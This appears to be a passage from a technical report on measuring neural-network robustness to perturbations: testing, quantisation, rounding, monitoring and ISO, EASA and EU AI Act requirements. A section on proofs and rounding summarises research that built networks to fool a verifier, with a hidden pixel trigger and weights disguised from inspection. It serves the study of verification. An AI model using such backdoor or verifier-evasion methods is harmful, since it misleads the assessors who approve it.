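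There are two good replies. First, the loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in commonly used image collections and found them large enough, in principle, for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, so the trade-off may come from current training methods. Second, the 43% may be realistic when there are attackers, since they can perturb every input they control. In either case, the assessor should set a separate minimum for accuracy on unperturbed data. If no available network meets both limits, the developer may need to change the system or narrow its domain of use.

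Another objection is that developers will learn to pass the test without making the network more robust in general. The LAION-C retraining experiment, described earlier, shows how much a network can improve on distortions included in its training. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a version will pass by luck. If a developer submits 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and each is given a new test of 299 trials, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

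If a network misreads signs in fog, adding foggy signs to its training data is a sensible repair, but it is a mistake to reuse the same images as evidence that the repair worked. Assessors can keep a final test set secret and include some perturbations that the developer hasn't seen. They can also require more trials when a developer makes several attempts. For 20 attempts, requiring 597 trials per version instead of 299 keeps the chance of wrongly accepting any version with a failure rate of 1% or more at about 5%. This works only if the assessor knows about all the attempts, including those that the developer ran privately on the same test.

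## Measurement before and after acceptance

An acceptance test result applies to one set of weights, run by particular software on particular hardware, with inputs from a particular period. If any of these changes, the result may no longer hold. Engineers also need measurements before the test, to choose requirements that a network can meet and to pick a network that is likely to meet them.

### Finding the perturbations

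ISO's draft of Part 3 describes two ways to draw up the list of perturbations. Working from the top down, engineers divide the intended use into parts. For the sign reader in the previous section, they might divide driving conditions into weather, lighting and road type, then divide lighting into low sun, headlights and tunnel entrances. Working from the bottom up, they search field recordings, including those of failures, for perturbations missing from the list, such as ice covering part of the camera's view.

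The draft recommends the top-down method at inception, when there may be no field data yet. During design, developers adjust the list from the bottom up and must set a threshold for any new risk they find. Failure reports are good evidence that a perturbation matters but poor evidence of how common it is, because people rarely report that a system worked.

Developers also need data with and without each perturbation. Suppose a network reads 96% of signs correctly in dry recordings and 90% in rainy ones. The rainy recordings may also be darker, so rain may not account for the whole difference. Adding simulated rain to the dry images creates pairs that differ only in the rain, but simulated rain may not look like real rain. Using both kinds of data helps show whether darker recordings or unrealistic rain is distorting the result.

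### Checking separability

Before training a network, developers can measure the distance between classes to find out whether a robustness requirement is impossible, because that distance limits the perturbation budget. If the closest readings from two classes are 0.8 apart in the L∞ norm, for example, no network can keep both labels under a budget above 0.4. ISO's 2023 standard places this separability check in the design and development stage.

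Collecting more examples can reduce the smallest distance between classes but can't increase it, so developers should repeat the check whenever they add data. They should also inspect the closest pairs, since a single mislabelled image can bring the distance close to zero. If the labels are right and the inputs are that similar, developers can reduce the budget, merge the classes, improve the sensor or narrow the domain of use.

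The same idea applies to physical perturbations. If motion blur is strong enough to make small images of a 30 sign and an 80 sign identical, no network can tell them apart, however the developers train it.

### Choosing a network without using up the test

Selecting the best of several networks exaggerates its score. Suppose ten candidates all have a true robust accuracy of 75%, and a developer tests each on its own random sample of 400 images. The highest score will average about 78%, purely by luck. Developers should therefore use development data to choose between candidates and keep the acceptance test set for the network they choose.

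Developers with little data can use cross-validation. They divide the development data into, say, five parts and train the network five times, each time leaving out a different part for testing. ISO's draft describes the result as only a rough estimate, but one suitable for comparing training methods. Developers can also train repeatedly on random resamples of the data. If one design's robust accuracy varies between 70% and 78% across training runs, a 2-point lead for another design in a single run is weak evidence that it is better.

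Both methods measure how well a training procedure works, so the developer still has to test the particular network that will go into use.

Rough measures are more useful during development than in acceptance testing. A developer can rank twenty candidates with a gradient search or a slope-based score and save formal verification for the best two or three. But a network with masked gradients may come first in this ranking, so the developer also needs to test the finalists with a search that doesn't rely on gradients.

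### Lower precision

Training software usually stores weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Before deployment, engineers often quantise the weights, which means converting them to numbers with far fewer bits. This saves memory and energy.

Suppose the target hardware stores each of the example network's weights in 4 bits, in steps of 0.25 from −2 to 1.75. The weight 2 becomes 1.75, and the others stay the same. At (1, 0.5), the output is 1.75 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.125, so the decision is still A. But the slopes change to 0.75 and 2.75, which reduces the L∞ robustness radius from 0.375 to 1.125/3.5 = 0.321. If the criterion requires the decision to hold for perturbations up to 0.35, the original network passes and the deployed one fails, which a tester would miss by comparing only their labels at (1, 0.5).

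*QEBVerif* (2022) describes a way to bound the quantisation error, which is the difference between the two networks' outputs, over a whole region of inputs. In the example, this error is 0.25·h1. For a budget of ε around (1, 0.5), h1 is at most 1.5 + 2ε, so the quantised network's margin is at least

(1.5 − 4ε) − 0.25·(1.5 + 2ε) = 1.125 − 4.5ε.

The original proof therefore carries over for budgets below 0.25. The true limit is 0.321. The calculation underestimates this limit because it combines the lowest original margin with the largest quantisation error, which occur at opposite corners of the ball.

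Quantisation can also do more harm on perturbed images than on clean ones. Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) measured this in *Recti-Q*, using ImageNet photographs and the strongest corruptions of ImageNet-C.

| Network and test | Full-precision accuracy | Accuracy with 4-bit weights | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-s, clean images | 79.85% | 78.94% | −0.91 |
| DeiT-s, contrast change | 39.46% | 33.84% | −5.62 |
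| DeiT-s, Gaussian noise | 33.18% | 28.88% | −4.30 |
| ResNet50, clean images | 80.38% | 80.31% | −0.07 |
| ResNet50, impulse noise | 19.83% | 19.68% | −0.15 |

After conversion to 4-bit weights, DeiT-s's performance drop under contrast change grew from 40.4 to 45.1 points. Contrast change is among the most difficult corruptions, so the average effect is probably smaller. ResNet50 seems almost unaffected, but its size only fell from 97.8 to 91.0 megabytes, while DeiT-s shrank from 84.2 to 26.2. The conversion apparently left most of ResNet50's weights at their original precision, so its result is not good evidence that networks of this type tolerate 4-bit weights.

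Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues also trained a small add-on that corrects the quantised network's class scores. It recovered 2.68 of the 5.62 points that DeiT-s had lost under contrast change, but it also raised ResNet50's accuracy under impulse noise to 27.04%, above the original 19.83%. The add-on must therefore do more than repair quantisation damage, so a network that includes it needs its own acceptance test.

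Other studies suggest that the effect of quantisation depends on the perturbation. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) cites experiments in which lower precision made networks more resistant to adversarial attacks but less resistant to natural corruptions. Some of the apparent resistance to attacks could come from gradient masking, since rounding can make the output change in jumps. Testers should repeat each kind of measurement after quantisation because one result may not predict another.

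Testing a full-precision network on corrupted images might help predict whether it will quantise badly. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) compares the full-precision versions of two networks on such images, one robust to quantisation and one brittle. The robust network tended to do better under many of the corruptions. Two networks are too few to justify relying on corruption tests for this purpose, but the result suggests the tests are worth studying.

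### Proofs and rounding

A proof can fail in deployment even if the weights stay the same, because most verifiers ignore rounding, which can depend on the order of operations.

Adding 100,000,000 to the example network's output and then subtracting it changes nothing in exact arithmetic, but it can change the decision in 32-bit floating point. Floating-point numbers of that size are 8 apart, so 3 + 100,000,000 rounds to 100,000,000. At (1, 0.5), 2·h1 is 3. If the computer adds the large number to this 3 and then subtracts it, the result is 0, so g is 0 − 0.5 − 1 = −1.5 and the decision is B. If the two large numbers cancel first, g is 1.5 and the decision is A. A valid proof about the exact network would be wrong for the first order of calculation.

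Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used this effect to build networks that mislead MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They tried 8,500 combinations of settings with three solvers, and MIPVerify missed existing counterexamples every time. They also designed a hidden trigger for a digit classifier that activates when the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05. That pixel is always black in MNIST, so ordinary tests never activate the trigger.

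The simplest of these networks contains enormous weights that an inspector would notice. Zombori and colleagues therefore spread each enormous weight over 20 or 50 layers. With 20 layers, a typical weight can be as small as 6.5. Making tiny changes to all the weights defends against this attack, but they expect that other attacks are possible.

Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained two networks to resist attacks, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. For each network, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened each one until the proof only just succeeded. They then ran the networks with five implementations of convolution, the main calculation in image networks, and searched for counterexamples within the perturbation limit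 covered by the proof. They found counterexamples for 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation.

The search succeeded in 8 of 64 cases for one graphics-processor routine and in 32 of 64 for another, which is faster but rounds less accurately. These are not failure rates for ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard deliberately moved the images to the edge of what MIPVerify could prove. The difference between routines is more useful to an engineer, since software may switch between them after an update or on a new processor. Jia and Rinard point out that proving a slightly larger budget than necessary, as a safety margin, gives no guarantee, because the rounding error in some networks could be much larger than the margin.

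In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified certifier that uses Lipschitz constants and makes no rounding errors of its own. The three networks it certified, trained on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, ran in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray found false guarantees, but only for L2 budgets of about two millionths or less. At the normal budgets of 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no counterexample to any guarantee.

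Murray then added large biases to each network's last hidden layer and cancelled them in the next layer. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but its rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The search now refuted 24 of the digit network's 9,549 guarantees, 204 of the clothing network's and 370 of the photograph network's. Rounding is therefore probably a minor problem at normal budgets for networks from a trusted source. It is more serious if an assessor has to approve a network from someone who might want to deceive them.

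Murray bounds the rounding error throughout the ball and requires a larger margin. If rounding could change the example network's margin by up to 0.01, a measured margin of 1.5 might be 1.49, and the perturbed input could lose another 0.01. The guaranteed L∞ radius would then be 1.48/4 = 0.37 instead of 0.375. This stricter check lowered robust accuracy only slightly on most of the networks he tested. Murray proved the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program that carries out the check has no such proof.

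Another remedy is to use whole numbers, which a computer can add in any order with the same result unless the total exceeds the permitted range. Jia and Rinard suggest quantisation partly for this reason. The proof then has to cover the quantised network, because changing the precision can change whether a network meets its specification. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, cite an example of this and note that researchers have also seen such differences in practical networks.

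Verifying the quantised version is also harder in theory. Henzinger and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-hard, while verifying a ReLU network with exact arithmetic is NP-complete. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE contains harder problems than NP. Henzinger and colleagues' techniques made an existing approach up to a thousand times faster, but quantisation still turns each ReLU into a step function with many steps, which standard linear methods handle badly.

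Engineers can also try to verify the program code directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the usual file formats for exchanging networks leave out most of these details, including the type of floating-point number. Its example is SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. This difference could invalidate a proof that an estimate can't move in the wrong direction, like the one engineers wanted for the bearing-life estimator.

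A robustness report should therefore record the number format, software library, calculation routine and hardware each result applies to. If one of these changes, engineers must work out which measurements to repeat. Aviation practice is similar. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, states that changing the platform that runs the network requires an impact analysis and that the earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

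### Monitoring in use

Once the system is in use, operators can test whether it still meets its thresholds on recent inputs. They should choose these inputs at random, because a collection of complaints or low-confidence cases would exaggerate the failure rate. They can measure stability by perturbing a recorded input and comparing the outputs, but they need people to label at least a sample of the inputs to measure accuracy.

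Recorded inputs already contain some perturbation. If a sensor reading is off by 0.1 and a tester adds 0.35, the tested value may be 0.45 from the true one. A test on recorded inputs can therefore be harsher than one that starts from accurate readings, so a worse result may not mean the network has deteriorated.

Repeating the acceptance test unchanged also causes false alarms. A network with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing the earlier test of 299 trials with no failures allowed, but about a 3% chance of passing it every month for a year. With 628 trials and two failures allowed, the chance of passing every month for a year rises to about 73%. Operators should respond to a failed check by testing a larger sample, unless the possible harm is severe enough to justify stopping the system at once.

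ISO's draft requires operators to base how often they test on the risk. Suppose dirt on the lens raises the sign reader's failure rate from 0.5% to 3% just after a check. If the car reads 1,000 signs a day, it makes 25 extra errors daily, or 175 before a weekly check and 750 before a monthly one. Monthly checks may be acceptable if the car only displays the speed limit, but not if it brakes automatically.

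Operators also have to check that inputs still belong to the domain of use. Some limits are easy to monitor, such as ISO's example of a system that requires faces to measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, which a program can check before it runs the network. But checking each input against its own limits can miss unusual combinations. If two sensors normally agree closely, a high reading from one and a low reading from the other may indicate a fault, even if both are within range.

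A detector for unusual inputs also makes errors. Suppose it flags 90% of inputs from outside the domain and 2% of those from inside, and that 50 of every 10,000 inputs come from outside. It will correctly flag 45 inputs and wrongly flag 199, so more than four out of five alarms are false. If the system relies on a person to handle unusual cases, testers have to measure both error rates and find out whether that person can handle so many alarms.

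Performance can fall even when every input is within the domain, because the mix of inputs can change, for example when the sign reader's car moves to the mountain region described earlier. Operators can detect this change by tracking the share of inputs from each group or region.

Sensors can also become less accurate as they age. The example network keeps its decision at (1, 0.5) for any error below 0.375. If the sensors' largest error grows from 0.35 to 0.4 over several years, the network and its radius stay the same, but the accepted budget no longer covers the errors that occur. Regular calibration can detect the increase before the network makes a wrong decision.

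### Regressions after retraining

Developers often retrain a network on recent data to correct such problems. The new version may be better on average but worse on particular inputs. If the old version classified an input correctly and the new one doesn't, researchers call the change a negative flip. The new version can also be less robust to perturbations of an input that both versions classify correctly.

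Suppose retraining changes the example network to

g(x) = 3·ReLU(x1 + x2) − 3·ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1.

The table compares two inputs that both versions classify as A.

| Input | Margin before | Margin after | L∞ radius before | L∞ radius after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.833 |
| Average | 2.25 | 3.5 | 0.563 | 0.583 |

The average radius has increased, but the input (1, 0.5) no longer meets the requirement of 0.35. Its margin has increased, so checking the margins would not reveal the regression. Its radius fell because an L∞ perturbation can now change the margin by up to 6 times the perturbation's size, compared with 4 times before.

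On a larger test set, a modest improvement can hide many regressions. If 80 of 1,000 inputs become robust and 50 stop being robust, robust accuracy rises by 3 percentage points. But if 40 of those 50 are among the test set's 100 images of tunnel entrances, robust accuracy on tunnel entrances falls by 40 points, unless some of the other tunnel images have improved. Developers can detect this drop only if they keep the result for each input. A criterion for updates can limit the number of regressions in each region, in addition to constraining the average.

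A proof may be lost just because the new network is harder to verify, so a tester should count an input as a definite regression only after finding a counterexample. Retraining the same design from a different random starting point also changes some results. Comparing several such runs shows how many regressions come from this variation and how many from the new data.

Developers should keep the old version's counterexamples and test the new version on them. But Bosman and colleagues found that the weak points of two networks only partly overlap, so testers also need to search the new version from scratch.

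Networks that keep learning in use need the continuous validation described earlier, because their weights may change within a day of passing the test. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration will initially focus on "learned" networks, whose weights stay fixed after deployment, rather than "learning" ones. Fixed weights let an assessor link a result to a known set of weights.

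### Re-evaluation and retirement

When assessors re-evaluate a system, for example halfway through its planned life, they need to separate changes in the network from changes in its inputs. They can do this by testing the accepted version and the current version on both old and new data. The robust accuracies in this table are invented.

| Version | Data from acceptance | Recent data |
|---|---|---|
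| Accepted network | 80% | 71% |
| Current network | 78% | 79% |

The accepted network scores 9 points lower on the recent data than on the old data, so the inputs have become harder for it. Retraining recovered 8 of those points but lost 2 on the old data. An assessor who had only the original score of 80% and the current score of 79% would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

The measuring tools may have changed too. A better attack could lower the measured robust accuracy of an unchanged network from 80% to 74%, while a better verifier could prove more inputs robust. Assessors should first repeat the measurement with the original tools and settings, then use the new ones. Developers therefore have to keep the accepted weights, the test inputs, the code that creates the perturbations, the random seeds and the versions of all the software.

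A series of results can also reveal a problem that no single result would show. Suppose yearly tests of 5,000 inputs find 20, 30 and then 45 failures. Every rate is below a limit of 1%, but the increase from 20 to 45 is unlikely to be due to chance, so the operator can look for the cause before the system exceeds the limit.

The final assessment at retirement completes this record. The designers of the replacement can then see which perturbations occurred in use, which ones the original list left out, and whether the budgets were realistic. If they also want to train the new network on the old system's recordings, they should first set aside some whole journeys for the acceptance test.

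## What standards and regulators ask for

Several standards and regulations describe the evidence that developers should produce about how perturbations affect a network. Most let the developer decide how large a perturbation the network must withstand and how often it may fail. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, while ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Some of the most detailed texts are still drafts.

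### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

Part 1, from 2021, is a technical report, a type of document ISO/IEC uses to give background. Its advice on test plans, mentioned earlier, is therefore not a requirement.

ISO/IEC (2023) published Part 2, a full International Standard on formal methods, in July 2023. Part 2 is meant to complement statistical testing throughout the life cycle. Its definitions of stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability contain no thresholds.

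Part 3 covers statistical methods and has the assessor set the limits. ISO dated its draft 8 December 2025 and warned that nobody may refer to it as an International Standard. BSI's British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), went out for comment in February 2026, and the text was a final draft by mid-year. A supplier who claims to follow Part 3 should therefore say which version.

These documents standardise the assessment, but a network can still fail an assessment that follows them. An assessor who applies a sound formal method to the example network at (1, 0.5), with an L∞ budget of 0.4, will find a counterexample where the network changes its decision. That assessment still fulfils a contract that requires only "an assessment according to ISO/IEC 24029-2", so the buyer also has to write the budget, the property and the pass mark into the contract.

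### EASA's objectives for aviation

EASA's guidance is more specific about what a company must show. EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024, for systems that assist people or work with them as a team. The paper lists numbered objectives for the applicant, the company that wants approval. These are the ones that bear most directly on perturbation measurements:

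| Objective | When it applies | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|---|
| LM-06 | After training | Document any optimisation that may change the model's behaviour, such as quantisation, and assess its effect. |
| LM-11 | Verification of the trained model | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm. |
| LM-12 | Verification of the trained model | Verify the model's stability across its whole domain of use. |
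| LM-13 | Verification of the trained model | Verify the model's robustness in adverse conditions. |
| LM-14 | Verification of the trained model | Use test data to check the predicted gap between errors in development and errors in use. |
| IMP-04 | Conversion for the target hardware | Identify every change to the trained model and validate its effect. |
| IMP-06 | Verification of the converted model | Check that no change has adversely altered the model's defined properties. |

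LM-11 and LM-12 use "stability" in different senses. LM-11 concerns changes to the training process, such as wrong labels, replaced data points or a different random starting point. An applicant could meet it by retraining the network many times and comparing the results. LM-12 concerns changes to the input in use, such as sensor noise, which is the meaning used so far. Evidence for one objective does not support the other, since a training procedure can reliably produce networks that are all sensitive to noise.

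EASA also separates stability from robustness. LM-12 covers the fluctuations engineers expect in operation, in both ordinary and unusual cases. LM-13 adds conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the data distribution, and "adversarial" test cases that don't come from the requirements but may still disrupt the system. ISO treats stability as part of robustness, so a test plan written in ISO's terms can't simply be relabelled for EASA.

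The whole domain of use is hard to cover with the available tools. EASA calls formal methods promising for LM-13 but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations. The bearing-life project ran into this limit and had to replace global properties with local ones. For now, an applicant will probably have to combine proofs around selected points with statistical tests across the domain, and justify the choice of points.

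EASA suggests using optimisation tools such as MILP to find adversarial inputs and adding them to the training data. Those inputs can no longer serve as test evidence. EASA warns more generally that returning to an earlier step after a disappointing test may invalidate the test data, so the applicant may need a new set.

LM-14 shows how a mathematical guarantee can exist and still be useless in practice. One bound in the concept paper limits the gap between the error in development and the error in use to

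√((d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of training examples, δ the permitted chance that the bound fails, and d the VC dimension, a measure of how complex a family of models is. With d = 10,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap could be as large as 55 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks and points to bounds calculated from a large test set instead. The failure-free trial counts given earlier, such as 299 for a limit of 1%, are of this second kind.

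The implementation objectives address the deployment problems from the previous section. Under IMP-01, the applicant states how far the converted model's outputs may differ from those of the trained model. Suppose this tolerance is 0.5 for the example network. The 4-bit version stays within the tolerance at (1, 0.5), but its robustness radius is only 0.321. The IMP-06 check would detect this loss of robustness only if the applicant had listed a radius of, for example, 0.35 among the properties to preserve. EASA expects applicants to need formal methods or other specific techniques for this check. IMP-07 adds an assessment of differences between the training and verification platforms, where rounding errors can matter.

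None of these objectives specifies a perturbation budget or a passing threshold. EASA describes them as usable but not definitive guidance, and following them does not guarantee approval. They can still affect an individual project, because EASA may refer to them in the documents that state what it expects for a certification.

### From research to aviation rules

EASA commissioned a two-year study from Airbus Protect and two other organisations to find out how applicants could meet the harder objectives. The resulting report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), has no legal force and does not bind EASA. One of the study's three tasks dealt with robustness and stability, and another with whether data sets are complete and representative.

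The second of these matters for perturbation tests because a test can cover only the conditions in its data. The consortium reviewed more than 80 references and identified over fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. None of the methods it tried could isolate even a few of these factors. It concluded that no single tool is sufficient and that experts have to interpret the results. A company therefore can't meet this part of the guidance with a coverage score alone.

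The consortium also classifies perturbations by whether they change pixels, the image domain, an object, the scene or a whole scenario. A norm ball directly covers only pixel changes. For a runway camera, noise changes pixels, while a vehicle entering the runway changes the scene and should change the output.

Two of the project's test cases had numerical targets. Software that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions was to have a word error rate of 10%, regardless of noise, accent or speaking speed. An inspection system for aircraft damage was to reach 95% accuracy. Each target applied only to its own application. Word error rate also doesn't reflect how serious an error is. One error in a ten-word instruction gives a rate of 10%, whether the software drops a "the" or turns flight level eight zero into nine zero.

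EASA has since turned to formal rules with its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA wrote them in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include robustness. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the second proposal will connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. EASA's list of rules to amend includes those on aircrew, air traffic management and aerodromes. The 2025 proposal does not itself require anyone to run a perturbation test.

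In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The consultation closed on 12 August. EASA also planned to draw on industry standards for its accepted methods, including ED-324/ARP6983, which the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE were developing together.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

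The AI Act applies to many more industries than EASA's rules. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. The provider is legally responsible for meeting this requirement, but the article does not specify what level is appropriate.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, examine how this wording relates to technical measurements. They find that the law splits what machine-learning researchers call robustness between two paragraphs. Article 15(4) covers unintentional errors, faults and inconsistencies, while Article 15(5) covers deliberate attempts to exploit a system's weaknesses, including adversarial examples.

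The relevant evidence can therefore depend on what caused a perturbation, even if the input is the same. In the earlier example with errors of up to 0.5 in each reading, independent random errors change the network's decision in about 4% of cases, but an attacker who controls both readings can change it every time. A low violation probability could support a claim under Article 15(4), but it would be almost no help with Article 15(5), for which the provider needs a worst-case search or a proof.

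This division is not strict, because the EU's Cybersecurity Act also treats accidental threats as a matter of cybersecurity, as Nolte and colleagues point out. A certificate under that act can count as compliance with the Article 15 cybersecurity requirements it covers, so it is unclear which definition of cybersecurity applies.

Article 15 applies to the whole system, while most of the measures described so far apply to a model. A system might pass even though its network has poor robust accuracy, because a second sensor catches the network's errors. It might also fail with a robust network if the software rescales the inputs wrongly. Providers therefore need to test the model to find faults and the complete system to show compliance.

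The Act also does not define "consistently" or "lifecycle". In the re-evaluation example, the accepted network's robust accuracy fell from 80% to 71% when assessors switched to recent data. Article 15 does not settle whether that is consistent performance. A provider can reduce the uncertainty by stating in advance how large a fall it will accept and what it will do if the fall is larger.

### The missing European standard

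Technical standards are supposed to fill these gaps. If the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and providers who follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among the subjects on which the Commission has requested standards, and explains that an annex will match the clauses of each standard to the Act.

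This work is late. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the first deadline was April 2025 and the second August 2026. Robustness is among the subjects furthest behind:

| Document | Subject | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity, including adversarial examples | Open for national comments from May; publication expected in January 2027 |
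| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Draft |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | German project opened on 4 August |

The first row comes from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg overview from July, and the second from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. Accuracy and robustness originally shared one draft, Part 2 of the series, whose comment period closed on 6 January 2026 (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2025). They now have separate parts. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the part on accuracy, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the part on robustness. The number prEN 18229-2 now refers to a draft on transparency, although one DIN entry still combines the old title with a summary of the new subject, so citing a draft by number alone may send readers to the wrong text.

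To save time, the European standards bodies decided in October 2025 that they could skip the final vote on a standard if the national consultation was positive, and address any comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Providers get standards sooner, but a first edition might contain problems that reviewers have already reported.

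Legislators have also given providers more time to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as decisions on university admission. The later date is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as toys. For aviation, Article 108 of the Act instead requires future aviation rules to take the high-risk requirements into account.

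If the robustness standard isn't ready by December 2027, providers will still have to comply with Article 15. They will have to defend their own choice of perturbations and limits, without the presumption of conformity that comes from following a harmonised standard.

### Road vehicles and medical devices

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for road vehicles that ranks below a full International Standard. Under it, manufacturers derive requirements for the AI system from the vehicle's safety requirements, then support them with a safety argument. Dong and colleagues use a similar method, working down from a target for the whole system.

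International rules are less settled. In June 2026, delegates were still discussing how a United Nations reference document should describe a lack of robustness, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Comments on AI-09-06 (consolidated reference document)* (2026). France wanted to keep adversarial manipulation of inputs on the list of risks.

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan that describes future changes, such as retraining, and the tests and acceptance criteria that each new version must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The manufacturer proposes the criteria, but the FDA sees them before the retrained network exists, so nobody can adjust them to fit the network's results.

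### Should there be common minimum values?

Leaving thresholds to the applicant makes technical sense. The two MLEAP targets, for speech and for damage inspection, are in different units. The consequences of an error also differ, and EASA (2026) argues that assurance effort should match the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. A warning that a pilot can check may need weaker evidence than an automatic manoeuvre.

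A fixed number can also be too high for some networks and too low for others. Suppose a regulator required every two-sensor network like the example to withstand L∞ perturbations of 0.35. This would be needlessly strict for sensors accurate to 0.05 and far too weak for sensors that can be off by 0.5. A company with the less accurate sensors might stop improving its network once it reached 0.35 and cite the official figure as proof that it had done enough.

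But applicants have an interest in choosing limits that their networks can meet. If two companies submit the same example network, and one tests it with a budget of 0.3 and the other with 0.4, the first passes and the second fails. An authority can correct this only if it has the time and expertise to question every budget. Nolte and colleagues quote the Commission's argument, in its impact assessment, that the law should include accuracy and robustness requirements so that "substandard operators need to improve their procedures". That improvement is difficult to enforce if the requirements have no measurable minimum.

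Uncertainty about how to comply is also expensive for conscientious companies. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) observes that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them. Each applicant may therefore have to invent a method and then persuade the authority to accept it.

Common rules for the measurement would solve much of this problem without setting one number for everyone. A regulator could require every budget to cover at least the largest error within the sensor's stated tolerance, every unresolved input to count as a failure, and every claimed failure rate to have a stated confidence level. The two companies with different sensors would then follow the same rule with different budgets. The rules would also have to specify the search or proof method so that scores are comparable.

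European guidance for large aeroplanes is a precedent for setting numbers at a higher level. It expects a catastrophic failure to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less, and the manufacturer then works out what each component must achieve. No one could demonstrate such a figure for a network by testing alone, because it would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. The manufacturer therefore has to rely on backups and limits on what the network controls.

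Common minimum values make most sense where many suppliers build the same function for the same conditions. Speed-limit sign readers are a good candidate, because every car on a road encounters the same signs, rain and tunnel entrances. A regulator could publish a shared set of perturbations and a maximum failure rate for each region, revise both as field data accumulate, and keep some test images secret. Manufacturers would still have to add perturbations specific to their own cameras, and set stricter limits if the car brakes automatically.
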